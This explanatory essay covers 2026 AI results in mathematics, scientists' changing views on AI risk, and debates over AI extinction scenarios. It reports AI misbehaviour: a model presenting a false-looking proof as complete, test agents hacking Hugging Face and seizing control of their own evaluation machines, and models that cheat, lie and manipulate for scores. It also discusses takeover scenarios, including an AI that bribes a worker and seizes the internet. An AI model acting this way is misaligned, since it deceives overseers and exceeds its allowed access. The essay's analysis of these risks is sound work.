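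Of the year's big results, this one has the clearest record of who did what. The model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who specializes in a nearby field, to check the proof, and the nine mathematicians published a shorter version. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), another team reports translating the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, but they assumed two older theorems without checking them.

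Mathematicians who studied the proof agreed that it was excellent but disagreed about what it showed about AI. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals. He had misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Even so, he bet that progress would not level off soon.

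Jacob Tsimerman, who later moved into AI safety, had looked for a counterexample and given up. He warned against calling the construction obvious in hindsight, and suggested that AI systems may be able to "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group of human experts with the right knowledge could also have found it if they had had a reason to look. She added that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

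*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the researchers' own system without internet access, later reached the same central idea. If so, the ability was not unique to OpenAI. But the researchers ran the test after the answer was public, so they already knew the problem was worth the effort.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that send each point to another using polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any given point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map could then undo the original everywhere.

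On 19 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a map in three dimensions for which this fails. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

- first coordinate: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- second coordinate: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- third coordinate: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore can't be undone, because there is no way to tell which of the three points to go back to. A reader can check with school algebra that all three points land there. For the second point, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

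Other mathematicians began working on the counterexample within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that an infinite family of similar maps appeared on 20 July and a geometric explanation on 23 July, and adds examples in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

People often count this among AI's successes, partly because Alpöge works at an AI company. Gao credits it to Alpöge. The formula proves the conjecture false, but readers can't tell from it how much of the search a machine did, so the result is much weaker evidence about AI than about polynomials.

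### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had found a flow that breaks down. As The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it. It forms a vortex that spirals inwards and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. The official rules allow such a force, but the result doesn't show whether a fluid can break down without one.

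The system used roughly 10,000 AI agents, all copies of one model, which worked in parallel and sent each other 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. People guided at least some of the work. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem, and its staff first tried smaller groups of agents on easier problems. Alpöge and Buckmaster allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

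Two weeks after the announcement, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, because its 166 pages are so hard to read. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it, and the company says it will not claim the prize. In October, news reports were still calling it a proposed solution.

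### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results from most areas of mathematics. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. People edited at least one of the write-ups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

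Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the company's claims in *On mass-produced math*. The company said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. If the rest hold up, Gowers's reason for relief in May no longer applies, because most of these results are general arguments of the kind he thought would need deeper ideas.

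It is not yet clear how many of the results are correct. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement entered into it, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet done so. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. An advisory group of mathematicians was consulted on the release but did not endorse the findings.

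Some of the manuscripts may take a long time to check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

When Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'", he may have meant that AI systems would not soon solve important research problems without help. If so, he was wrong within about three months. By September he had signed the Fields medallists' letter, and OpenAI had named him to its advisory group. He may instead have meant that mathematicians would still be needed to decide what is worth asking and to build theories, which these results do not refute. The First Proof team said in June that it had no concrete proposal for testing AI's ability to do these things. Gowers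 guesses that AI will soon be good at them too.

### From theorems to danger

The Royal Society letter and many individual mathematicians go from results like these to a wider alarm. Set out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

1. AI systems reached expert level in mathematics within months.
2. Mathematics is hard, and experts can check the results.
3. So the systems are probably about as strong in other fields.
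4. So warnings that AI is dangerous deserve belief.

There is good evidence that AI systems have reached expert level, if that means proving clearly stated claims. First Proof is better evidence than the famous results, because its organisers chose the problems before anyone knew which ones the systems could solve, whereas reports of famous results leave out the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI search for Lean proofs of 353 open Erdős problems solved nine. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 attempts, or roughly 9%, although the company published only those it judged significant. A low success rate does not rule out expertise, since human experts also fail at most open problems. But it does mean that the systems look strongest when someone gives them a long list of problems and publishes only the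 successes. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures drawn at random to try to avoid this bias.

The results persuaded people whom company announcements had not, because experts can check mathematics for themselves. No mathematician has to trust OpenAI about the unit distance problem, or Anthropic about the three points that the Jacobian map sends to a single point. But longer output is harder to check. A specialist can follow a proof of a few pages in an afternoon, while 166 dense pages or 722 manuscripts may take years, and until then most mathematicians rely on a computer check or a colleague's opinion.

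The third step is the weakest of the four as an inference from mathematics alone, but there are other reasons to accept it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are general products that people also use for writing and programming. Gowers attributed AI's advantage to encyclopaedic knowledge and the freedom to try approaches that are unlikely to work, both of which would be useful in many subjects. The Navier–Stokes run, in which thousands of agents worked together for days, also suggests that AI can organise long projects.

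However, mathematics is an unusually favourable field because, as the Leiden group noted, developers can train models on automatically checked proofs. How far the skill carries over to another field probably depends on whether answers there can also be checked automatically. The two areas that the Royal Society mathematicians named, cybersecurity and biological agents, differ in this respect. A computer can quickly test whether an attack on software works, much as it can check a proof, but testing a pathogen takes a laboratory, materials and time. So success in mathematics is a fair reason to expect strength in hacking and a weaker reason to expect it in biology. Direct tests of the models in either field would be better evidence than their results in mathematics.

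The last step needs a premise about a system's goals, which no theorem can establish. The June referees did find a small mismatch between what users wanted and what they got. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had instructions not to return until it had a complete proof, but on the geometry problem it returned something that only looked like one. Wood had warned in May that it would often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. This is a reason to distrust a system's reports of its own success, but it falls far short of showing that a system would try to take control.

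Capability still matters to the warnings because it affects how soon they might apply. People who dismissed the risk because powerful AI seemed decades away now have much less reason to, at least if the skill extends beyond mathematics. The results are also relevant to deliberate misuse, which needs only a capable system. Mathematicians who followed these results therefore had good reason to examine the warnings, but would have to look outside mathematics for evidence about how AI systems behave.

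## How individual scientists say they changed their minds

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto is the best-known mathematician to have left research because of AI, but he wrote about extinction before most of the results that alarmed his colleagues. In 2025, the year before an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, he published a paper on how AI might kill all or almost all humans. His co-author was Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher and a friend from mathematics camp.

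Stories such as Tsimerman's, like medical case reports, can be compared only if each records the same details. For scientists who worry about AI, the useful details are what they believed before, what changed their minds, which person or source the message came from, and what they did next.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives two reasons for Tsimerman's decision. Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed, and he feared that AI could kill everyone. He has said he holds these views separately, and a mathematician could easily accept one without the other.

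In Quanta Magazine's profile *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (23 July 2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics "within two years", or by about mid-2028. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he feared they would be preparing for a career that might not exist. He most loves being the first to solve a hard problem. In May he wrote on X that many people who enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem-solving might give it up if that disappeared. In an exchange with Daniel Litt, he pointed out that mathematicians who build theories also have to solve problems.

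It is harder to say how Tsimerman came to fear extinction. Critch is an obvious candidate for having persuaded him, since he worked on AI safety and was a longtime friend, but their friendship doesn't show who persuaded whom. Tsimerman said in Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* that he had been saying these things for a while and people hadn't been listening. The 2025 paper supports this and shows that his worry began before the famous results of 2026, although they may have made it more urgent.

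On 23 July, hours after he received the Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, he answered a question about AI at the winners' press conference by saying that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told a reporter from Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

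According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, Jackson told the Toronto Star that he considered AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place for him to work on it was inside a lab. Within two months he had changed his mind about where to work, though he was just as worried. In September he and Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a non-profit that plans to work with OpenAI and other labs. In the German interview *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"), he describes this as a step he took instead of the OpenAI job.

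Tsimerman told a physics journalist in Ultracold's *World's best mathematicians discuss AI with me* that AI research had not yet given him the joy he found in mathematics, but that the size of the risks compelled him to switch. On the podcast TOE (2026), ten days after winning the medal, he discussed grieving over the change and described his departure from academia as temporary. He also made his case on mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a podcast for doubters.

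Another possible explanation for why he left in July 2026, rather than a year earlier, is that he had won the Fields Medal and had no comparable prize left to pursue. At 16, he got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and retired from competitions, reasoning that he could only spoil his record. He told Quanta that he had let himself become obsessed with the Fields Medal two years before he won it, and had given up enjoyable side projects for work that might impress the judges. But he had published the paper on extinction while he was still competing for the medal.

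### What his colleagues objected to

Many mathematicians at the congress saw the move as a betrayal. Several told Scientific American that Tsimerman was irresponsibly adding to young people's fears about their careers and was naïve to think he could change OpenAI from within. Some thought giving him the medal had been a mistake, since it is meant to free young mathematicians for a lifetime of research. A mathematics professor who spoke off the record to Coda Story called the move "a dick move". Luca Ambrogioni, who works on machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

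Tsimerman wasn't hurt by the complaints and replied that he wanted to break a taboo against saying things that are true but frightening. Geordie Williamson, who has written papers with AI companies and counts himself among the more enthusiastic mathematicians, was sad rather than angry. "It feels like a harbinger of things to come," he said. He also said he would press a button to make AI go away if he had one, because everything was happening too fast.

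These objections are about careers, the medal and OpenAI, and none addresses whether AI could kill people. The hostile reception is therefore poor evidence that his colleagues had considered the extinction argument and rejected it, though it doesn't show that they accepted it either.

### Timothy Gowers

Timothy Gowers has described a change of mind that was still under way. Until recently, climate change worried him more than AI did, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate.

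In November 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked on Twitter for a long recorded conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on why credible people believed in the danger. Somebody suggested Gowers. The two talked for three hours in January 2025, with the broadcaster Liv Boeree as host. At the time, Gowers's main objection was that an AI system would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. The recording was never released. Gowers thinks the most likely reason is that his objections were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky, though he also had trouble with the sound.

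Part of him had been avoiding the subject. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and made no big effort to prevent it. He compares this to a choice he made long ago about *Animal Liberation*, the philosopher Peter Singer's book on the treatment of animals. People had told him that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian, so he never read it and carried on eating meat.

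In September 2026 Tsimerman asked Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of MAISI, an organisation that works on the risk. Gowers was neither an expert nor as concerned as Tsimerman, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to think about it seriously. He decided to think harder about it himself only after agreeing to join. Something similar had happened when he cut down on meat because of the climate and afterwards found that he cared more about animals.

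A few weeks later, at a conference dinner, Gowers sat next to Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety. She gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He had been avoiding the book for the same reason he had avoided Singer's. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he expected, partly because reviews had lowered his expectations.

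Gowers also read up on an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. AI agents the company was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without explicit instructions to do so. Gowers admits that when he began writing about extinction, he had been "too lazy" to read about the incident in detail and so had missed some of its more disturbing aspects.

When he published his post on 16 October, he said he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of worry. He wanted to nudge readers whose views were roughly what his had been a little while before. He had realised that his old objections were the ones people think of first, and that they have standard replies. He wanted anyone who still held those objections to know that they needed to answer the replies.

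Meeting Yudkowsky in January 2025 had apparently not changed Gowers's mind, but he found Yudkowsky's book useful 21 months later. By then AI systems had started to solve research problems, a fellow medallist had changed careers, and Gowers had agreed to sit on the panel. He was also more receptive than before. His account can't separate these influences, so it doesn't show that books work better than conversations.

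His reluctance to read is perhaps the most useful detail, because few people would admit to it. It means that some scientists who are not worried about AI may have avoided the argument instead of judging it weak, because they suspect that believing it would demand a lot of them.

### Accounts from other fields

The physics journalist behind Ultracold went to Philadelphia suspicious of "doomy" language about AI, which can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful. The journalist found it a little unsettling to hear such warnings from Tsimerman, one of the best mathematicians of his generation. Tsimerman asked whether the journalist would also object to someone warning about nuclear weapons. The journalist thought the analogy was imperfect and was still unsure afterward whether AI could kill everyone, but believed more firmly that governments should regulate it much more tightly.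 That belief also rested on other harms, including damage to the environment and to human relationships.

Tim Harford, an economist and journalist, is unimpressed by estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) writes that forecasters are usually tested by setting a deadline and waiting, which works poorly for forecasts of human extinction. He prefers to forecast smaller disasters that people can observe. He cites a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, in which AI systems make the predictions. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. For a catastrophe from any cause, the figure is 8.5% by 2050. Harford worries that the danger from AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics, financial collapse and climate change, though he doesn't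 say it is unreal.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued about AI for years and knows the case for worry, but it has not persuaded him. Some of his side of the latest exchange comes from an opponent, the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Alexander complains that at each stage since about 2019, Pinker has doubted that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Pinker had declined a public debate because he thinks debates in person are confrontational and bad at finding the truth. Aaronson, the complexity theorist who worked at OpenAI, had argued with him earlier.

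Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert and entrepreneur, changed his mind in the opposite direction from Tsimerman. He was reading Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about AI doom as early as 2016. He told Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, that he no longer believes in it. He expects security failures to do damage short of extinction, which would give people time to learn and to stop dangerous development. He has written that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed", though he still supports AI safety work.

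### Mathematicians who saw the same results

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago won a Fields Medal on the same day as Tsimerman and sat with him on the press conference panel. He described himself as "on the more optimistic side". He expects mathematicians to come up with new theories and ideas while AI handles some of the technical details. He thinks they will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves, and that the joy of the subject will remain.

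The reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 people at the congress, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work. Many held views close to Deng's. Several were using AI as a tool within larger projects:

- Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, pays $200 a month for a system that searches the literature, fills gaps in proofs and reviews his drafts. He chooses the project and the methods, and wants AI to work on his ideas rather than replace them.
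- Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct an example with special properties, which he said would have been very difficult to find even with an ordinary computer program.
- Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said colleagues feel less threatened when AI works as a powerful search engine than when it proves results directly. He thought younger mathematicians were generally more anxious because they are less established.

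The reporter did not choose these people at random, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI safety among other causes, sponsored the post. The post's main finding was optimism about mathematical work. Deng and the interviewees said little about extinction, and someone optimistic about careers might still fear it. The reporter also quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who separated the future of mathematics from the risk of catastrophe in 2014, when he wrote that mathematics would probably be fine unless machines completely surpassed human mental powers and ended civilisation.

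Michael Harris of Columbia University, who has criticised the mechanisation of mathematics in a newsletter for five years, shares some of Tsimerman's alarm about the profession but objects to how Tsimerman responded. Harris told Scientific American that a Fields medallist who predicts the end of human mathematicians is bound to discourage people from entering the subject. He wants mathematicians to resist AI collectively, as graphic artists and screenwriters have tried to do, instead of working with AI companies.

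In a remark quoted by BetaKit, Peter Woit, also at Columbia, says the trouble for competitive people is both that AI agents may beat them and that "the game is now being played very differently". He has little interest in competitive problem-solving and had not used the new tools, so he makes no strong claim about what they can do.

Younger critics have other concerns. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York has called on mathematicians to refuse AI altogether and to oppose its development. He told Coda Story that he was also thinking of the environmental and financial risks of the AI boom. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, described language models as "an existential threat to the mathematical community". Chu was writing about the loss of a way of life, not the threat to human survival that Tsimerman fears.

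### How the routes compare

The fuller accounts, along with the short explanation in the Royal Society letter, give the following picture.

| Who | View beforehand | What moved them | Who or what carried the message | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | Already feared extinction by 2025 | Fast AI progress, for his view of mathematics; unclear for extinction | Perhaps Critch | Left research and co-founded MAISI |
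| Gowers | More worried about climate change | A request to advise MAISI, then reading | Tsimerman, Wang and a book | Joined the panel and published his doubts |
| Royal Society signatories | Not stated | AI results in mathematics | Former employees of AI companies | Asked the society to declare an emergency |
| Ultracold's journalist | Suspicious of "doomy" language | Tsimerman's candour | An interview | Argued for tighter regulation |
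| Korman | Feared AI doom in 2016 | Expects smaller failures to come first | Bostrom's writing, for the original fear | Argues against a focus on extinction |

AI results in a scientist's own field seem to change minds mainly by making other people's warnings more credible. Times Higher Education, for example, quotes the Royal Society mathematicians as saying that the rise of AI "in our domain of expertise" persuaded them to take the warnings seriously. But such results don't persuade everyone who understands them. Deng had much the same training as Tsimerman and could follow the same news, and still expected AI to remain a helper.

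Most of the accounts of growing concern include a person the scientist trusted or respected. Critch was Tsimerman's friend, Tsimerman recruited Gowers, and Wang handed Gowers the book. The pattern goes back at least to the Copenhagen taxi ride when Jaan Tallinn told Huw Price about his fear of an AI accident. Such people do more than pass on arguments, which anyone can find online. Gowers already knew that the book existed, but Tsimerman and Wang gave him an occasion to read it and a reason to stop putting it off. A scientist with different friends might have been given a different book, and a colleague's influence is not evidence that the colleague is right.

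Books give people a connected argument, which news stories rarely do, but their effect may not last. Korman read Bostrom and later changed his mind. Gowers described how a book had affected him only a couple of weeks after he finished reading it, which was too soon to tell whether the effect would last.

Incidents may matter most for when people change their minds. In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economist Noah Smith wondered why Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted so much more attention than earlier ones. He considered the Navier–Stokes result, the Hugging Face attack and a general sense that AI had become much smarter, but could not say which mattered. Dario Amodei, an AI insider, named the attack as one reason he had become more worried. But people interpret such incidents according to what they already believe. Someone who fears loss of control sees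 a hack by AI agents as an early case of it, while Korman thinks such failures are how people will learn to prevent something worse.

### Whose accounts become public

At least eight outlets published interviews or conversations with Tsimerman in the second half of 2026, including Quanta, Scientific American, New Scientist, the Toronto Star and the Süddeutsche Zeitung. They all featured the same mathematician, but someone who saw them all might think that mathematicians everywhere were leaving for AI safety. His story was unusually newsworthy because he had just won his field's highest honour and was giving up research. Reporters would have much less to write about a mathematician who read Yudkowsky's book, disagreed and continued doing research.

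People who stop worrying about AI are also harder to notice. Korman's change of mind is on record because he works in security and argues about AI in public, and because Shapira, who runs the show Doom Debates, wanted an opponent. Pinker and Harford aren't typical of unpersuaded people either, since both write for a living.

Most of the students who spoke to Scientific American about AI, whether excited or frustrated, wouldn't give their names because they feared for their careers. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that many mathematicians had been discussing their critical views only in private, though some had started to speak more openly. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical writer complains that the news treats industry insiders as the experts and marginalises the industry's critics. People worried about extinction may stay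 quiet for the same reasons, so it is hard to know which views are underrepresented in public.

Tsimerman's account relies less on memory than most, because his 2025 paper and his posts from May 2026 record what he thought before he became famous for it. Gowers wrote down his doubts before he had resolved them, so his account is less exposed to hindsight. Even so, he says he can't easily separate his own ideas from those he has read. He remembers his arguments of January 2025 as elementary, but he made that judgment after learning the standard replies. If the three-hour recording were released, it could show whether he is being too hard on himself.

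## The arguments outsiders weigh, and where they hold or fail

Gowers thinks of arguments about AI extinction as layered. The bottom layer contains people's first objections to the idea that AI could kill everyone. The next layer contains the standard replies, the one after that contains the answers to those replies, and so on. He is disheartened when climate change deniers repeat a bottom-layer argument whose rebuttal they could find in two seconds. But a standard reply can still be wrong, so knowing the upper layers doesn't settle which side is right.

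### How AI could kill everyone

Many people begin by asking how a computer program could kill eight billion people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers an answer. It defines omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman suspected that people might privately find such events plausible but feel strange mentioning them, and hoped that describing them in public would build support for preventing them.

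They classify omnicides by asking whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. This gives five categories, and they tell one story for each:

- Nobody intends it. Robots become workers, friends and, in some countries, legal persons who can hold office. They come to produce and consume most goods, so solar panels earn more from farmland than crops do. People no longer have the money or votes to object, and most of them starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.
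- States intend it. Automation makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from war. Leaders who want to look tough program red lines into fleets of millions of drones. One border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, until the fighting becomes a world war.
- Institutions intend it. Robotics companies become self-sufficient, and their staff grow more loyal to them than to their countries. Fighting breaks out between companies and governments. One company secretly develops a pathogen, along with a vaccine that it hopes to use in bargaining. It releases the pathogen, the bargaining fails, and most people die.
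- Individuals intend it. People commit atrocities for fun in realistic simulated worlds, and a few come to want the real thing. Small groups use the simulations to rehearse an attack on all of humanity until they have worked out the problems.
- AI intends it. A social media system that learned by imitating people has picked up a human-like desire to survive. It bribes and frightens a worker at another company into copying a more general AI for it, and the two systems seize the internet and many robots. After a war over whether to accept their rule, they keep the survivors content until machines can run the economy alone. Then they harvest the biosphere, people included, for materials and fuel.

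Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are exhaustive, as they claim, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intention must have belonged to a state, another institution, some individuals or an AI. An event can fit several categories, so they assign it to the first one that fits. They also borrow a legal rule about intent, under which an omnicide counts as intentional if a government means to kill only its enemies and almost everyone dies as a result.

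The list is exhaustive only for killing. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, and the paper includes an apology in case this omission is a moral failing. It also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so it covers extinction risk but not all existential risk.

An exhaustive list also gives no probabilities. Someone could sort alien invasions just as completely, by whether the aliens meant to kill and who sent them, without making an invasion any more likely. Critch and Tsimerman point out that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide. That is true by definition, but preventing a kind that was never going to happen takes no effort. Their paper answers people who say they can't imagine how AI could kill everyone, but it gives no reason to put the chance at 20% rather than 0.02%.

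The stories can make a risk seem more or less likely than it is. Vivid detail makes a story easier to believe, but each added detail makes it less likely to happen as told. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening. In the paper's story about companies, AI firms automate most of their own research in 2025, which did not happen. But each category includes every story of its kind, so one far-fetched story doesn't show that the whole category is far-fetched.

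The same applies to Steven Pinker's latest criticism. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote. In the passage, an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that the forecasters' most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away, but the killing in the story happens in mid-2030. Even if this story is absurd, that is little evidence against the others. The physicist Michael Nielsen uses a biological weapons scenario more cautiously in his essay *ASI existential risk*. He starts with a simple sketch, improves it by criticising it, and warns that the scenario isn't meant to convince anyone.

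### Whether AI wants anything

The story in which an AI intends to kill people assumes that the AI wants something, and many outsiders reject that assumption. Gowers's main objection in January 2025 was roughly that it isn't clear that AI systems want anything, so it isn't clear why one would try to kill everyone. The argument is appealing because a chatbot has no body, while human wants come with feelings and bodily needs.

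The standard reply is that a system can be dangerous if it acts as though it had a goal, whatever is going on inside it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Stockfish, a top chess program, "wants" to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Stockfish protects its king, sets traps and adapts to its opponent's moves, and it will beat a person even if they decide it has no wants.

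So Gowers uses "want" in two ways in his objection. AI systems may well have no wants if wanting requires feelings, but they don't need feelings to do harm. If wanting only means steering towards an outcome, many programs already do it.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* quotes the line about the dictionary and considers the reply a retreat. The essay accuses people like Yudkowsky of first predicting that machines will develop malign intentions, then insisting that it doesn't matter whether they have any. It argues that real wanting matters because wanting changes what a system will do. The chess example does have a weakness of this kind, since Stockfish pursues victory only on the board. It doesn't take over other computers to get more thinking time, or stop its opponent from unplugging it. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to expect future systems to pursue goals much more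 broadly.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes this objection without relying on consciousness. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that people use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have a sense of self, a deep urge to stay alive, and drives that they bring to every situation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and no stake in their own survival. He says a chatbot will sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks it anything.

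Boudry treats deception the same way. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but the genes for those wings spread because the trick works. In his view, the future of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks it produces only the appearance of deception, as it might produce the appearance of love, though he admits that the appearance can be worrying enough.

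Boudry's point about deception is weaker for a model in training. If deceiving earns a higher score, the habit becomes stronger, much as the moth's wing pattern did, and the finished model may keep it. His sleeping chatbot is also a poor example of the agents that companies now build, such as those that ran for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. One of his readers argued in the comments that AI agents already pursue goals for short periods and that those periods are quickly getting longer.

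Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, explains that how broadly a system pursues its goals is a matter of degree. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes. Such a system has reason to control everything that might affect its score. A simple thermostat is near the other extreme. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a smarter thermostat might open the windows, and one close to the maximising end might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire.

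Grace, an AI safety researcher, thinks many AI systems may be useful without pursuing a goal single-mindedly. A program could run a company's social media or tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so. If more single-minded systems cause trouble for their owners, companies have a commercial reason not to build them. But customers will pay for agents that need less supervision, which gives companies a reason to make their systems more single-minded. Neither argument shows how far companies will go, or how single-minded a system must be before it threatens everyone.

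Recent evidence suggests that systems with no urge to survive can still go well beyond what people asked for. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation, followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would.

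Christiano also names two main things the attack lacked. The agents did not treat humans as obstacles, and they did not aim to take over completely. These are the steps Boudry doubts. So the attack is good evidence that an AI system can cause serious harm without human-like wants, but much weaker evidence that it would go on to kill everyone. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but takeover is a broader outcome than extinction. He is also an insider, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

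Even if Gowers's old objection were completely right, it would not rule out most of Critch and Tsimerman's list. States, companies and terrorists can want to kill whether or not machines have motives. If AI systems cannot intend anything, the deaths in the fifth story would simply count as unintentional.

### The case in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something much stronger than the possibility of disaster. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the first of the book's three sections contains the basic case, which goes roughly like this:

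1. Companies grow AI systems instead of designing them in detail. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the system does well, and nobody can read its goals off those numbers.
2. Training on hard tasks favours systems that persist and work around obstacles. As they improve, they behave more and more as if they wanted things.
3. What they end up pursuing will differ from what their makers intended. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
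4. A superintelligence could get more of almost anything it pursued by using the resources that people need to live.
5. It would win any conflict, and people would have no second chance to correct the mistake.

An AI would not need to hate people to kill them all. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) compares this to humans nearly driving chimpanzees extinct without meaning to. Aaronson, who read a draft of the book, wrote a post with the same title that summed up Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that an AI might kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

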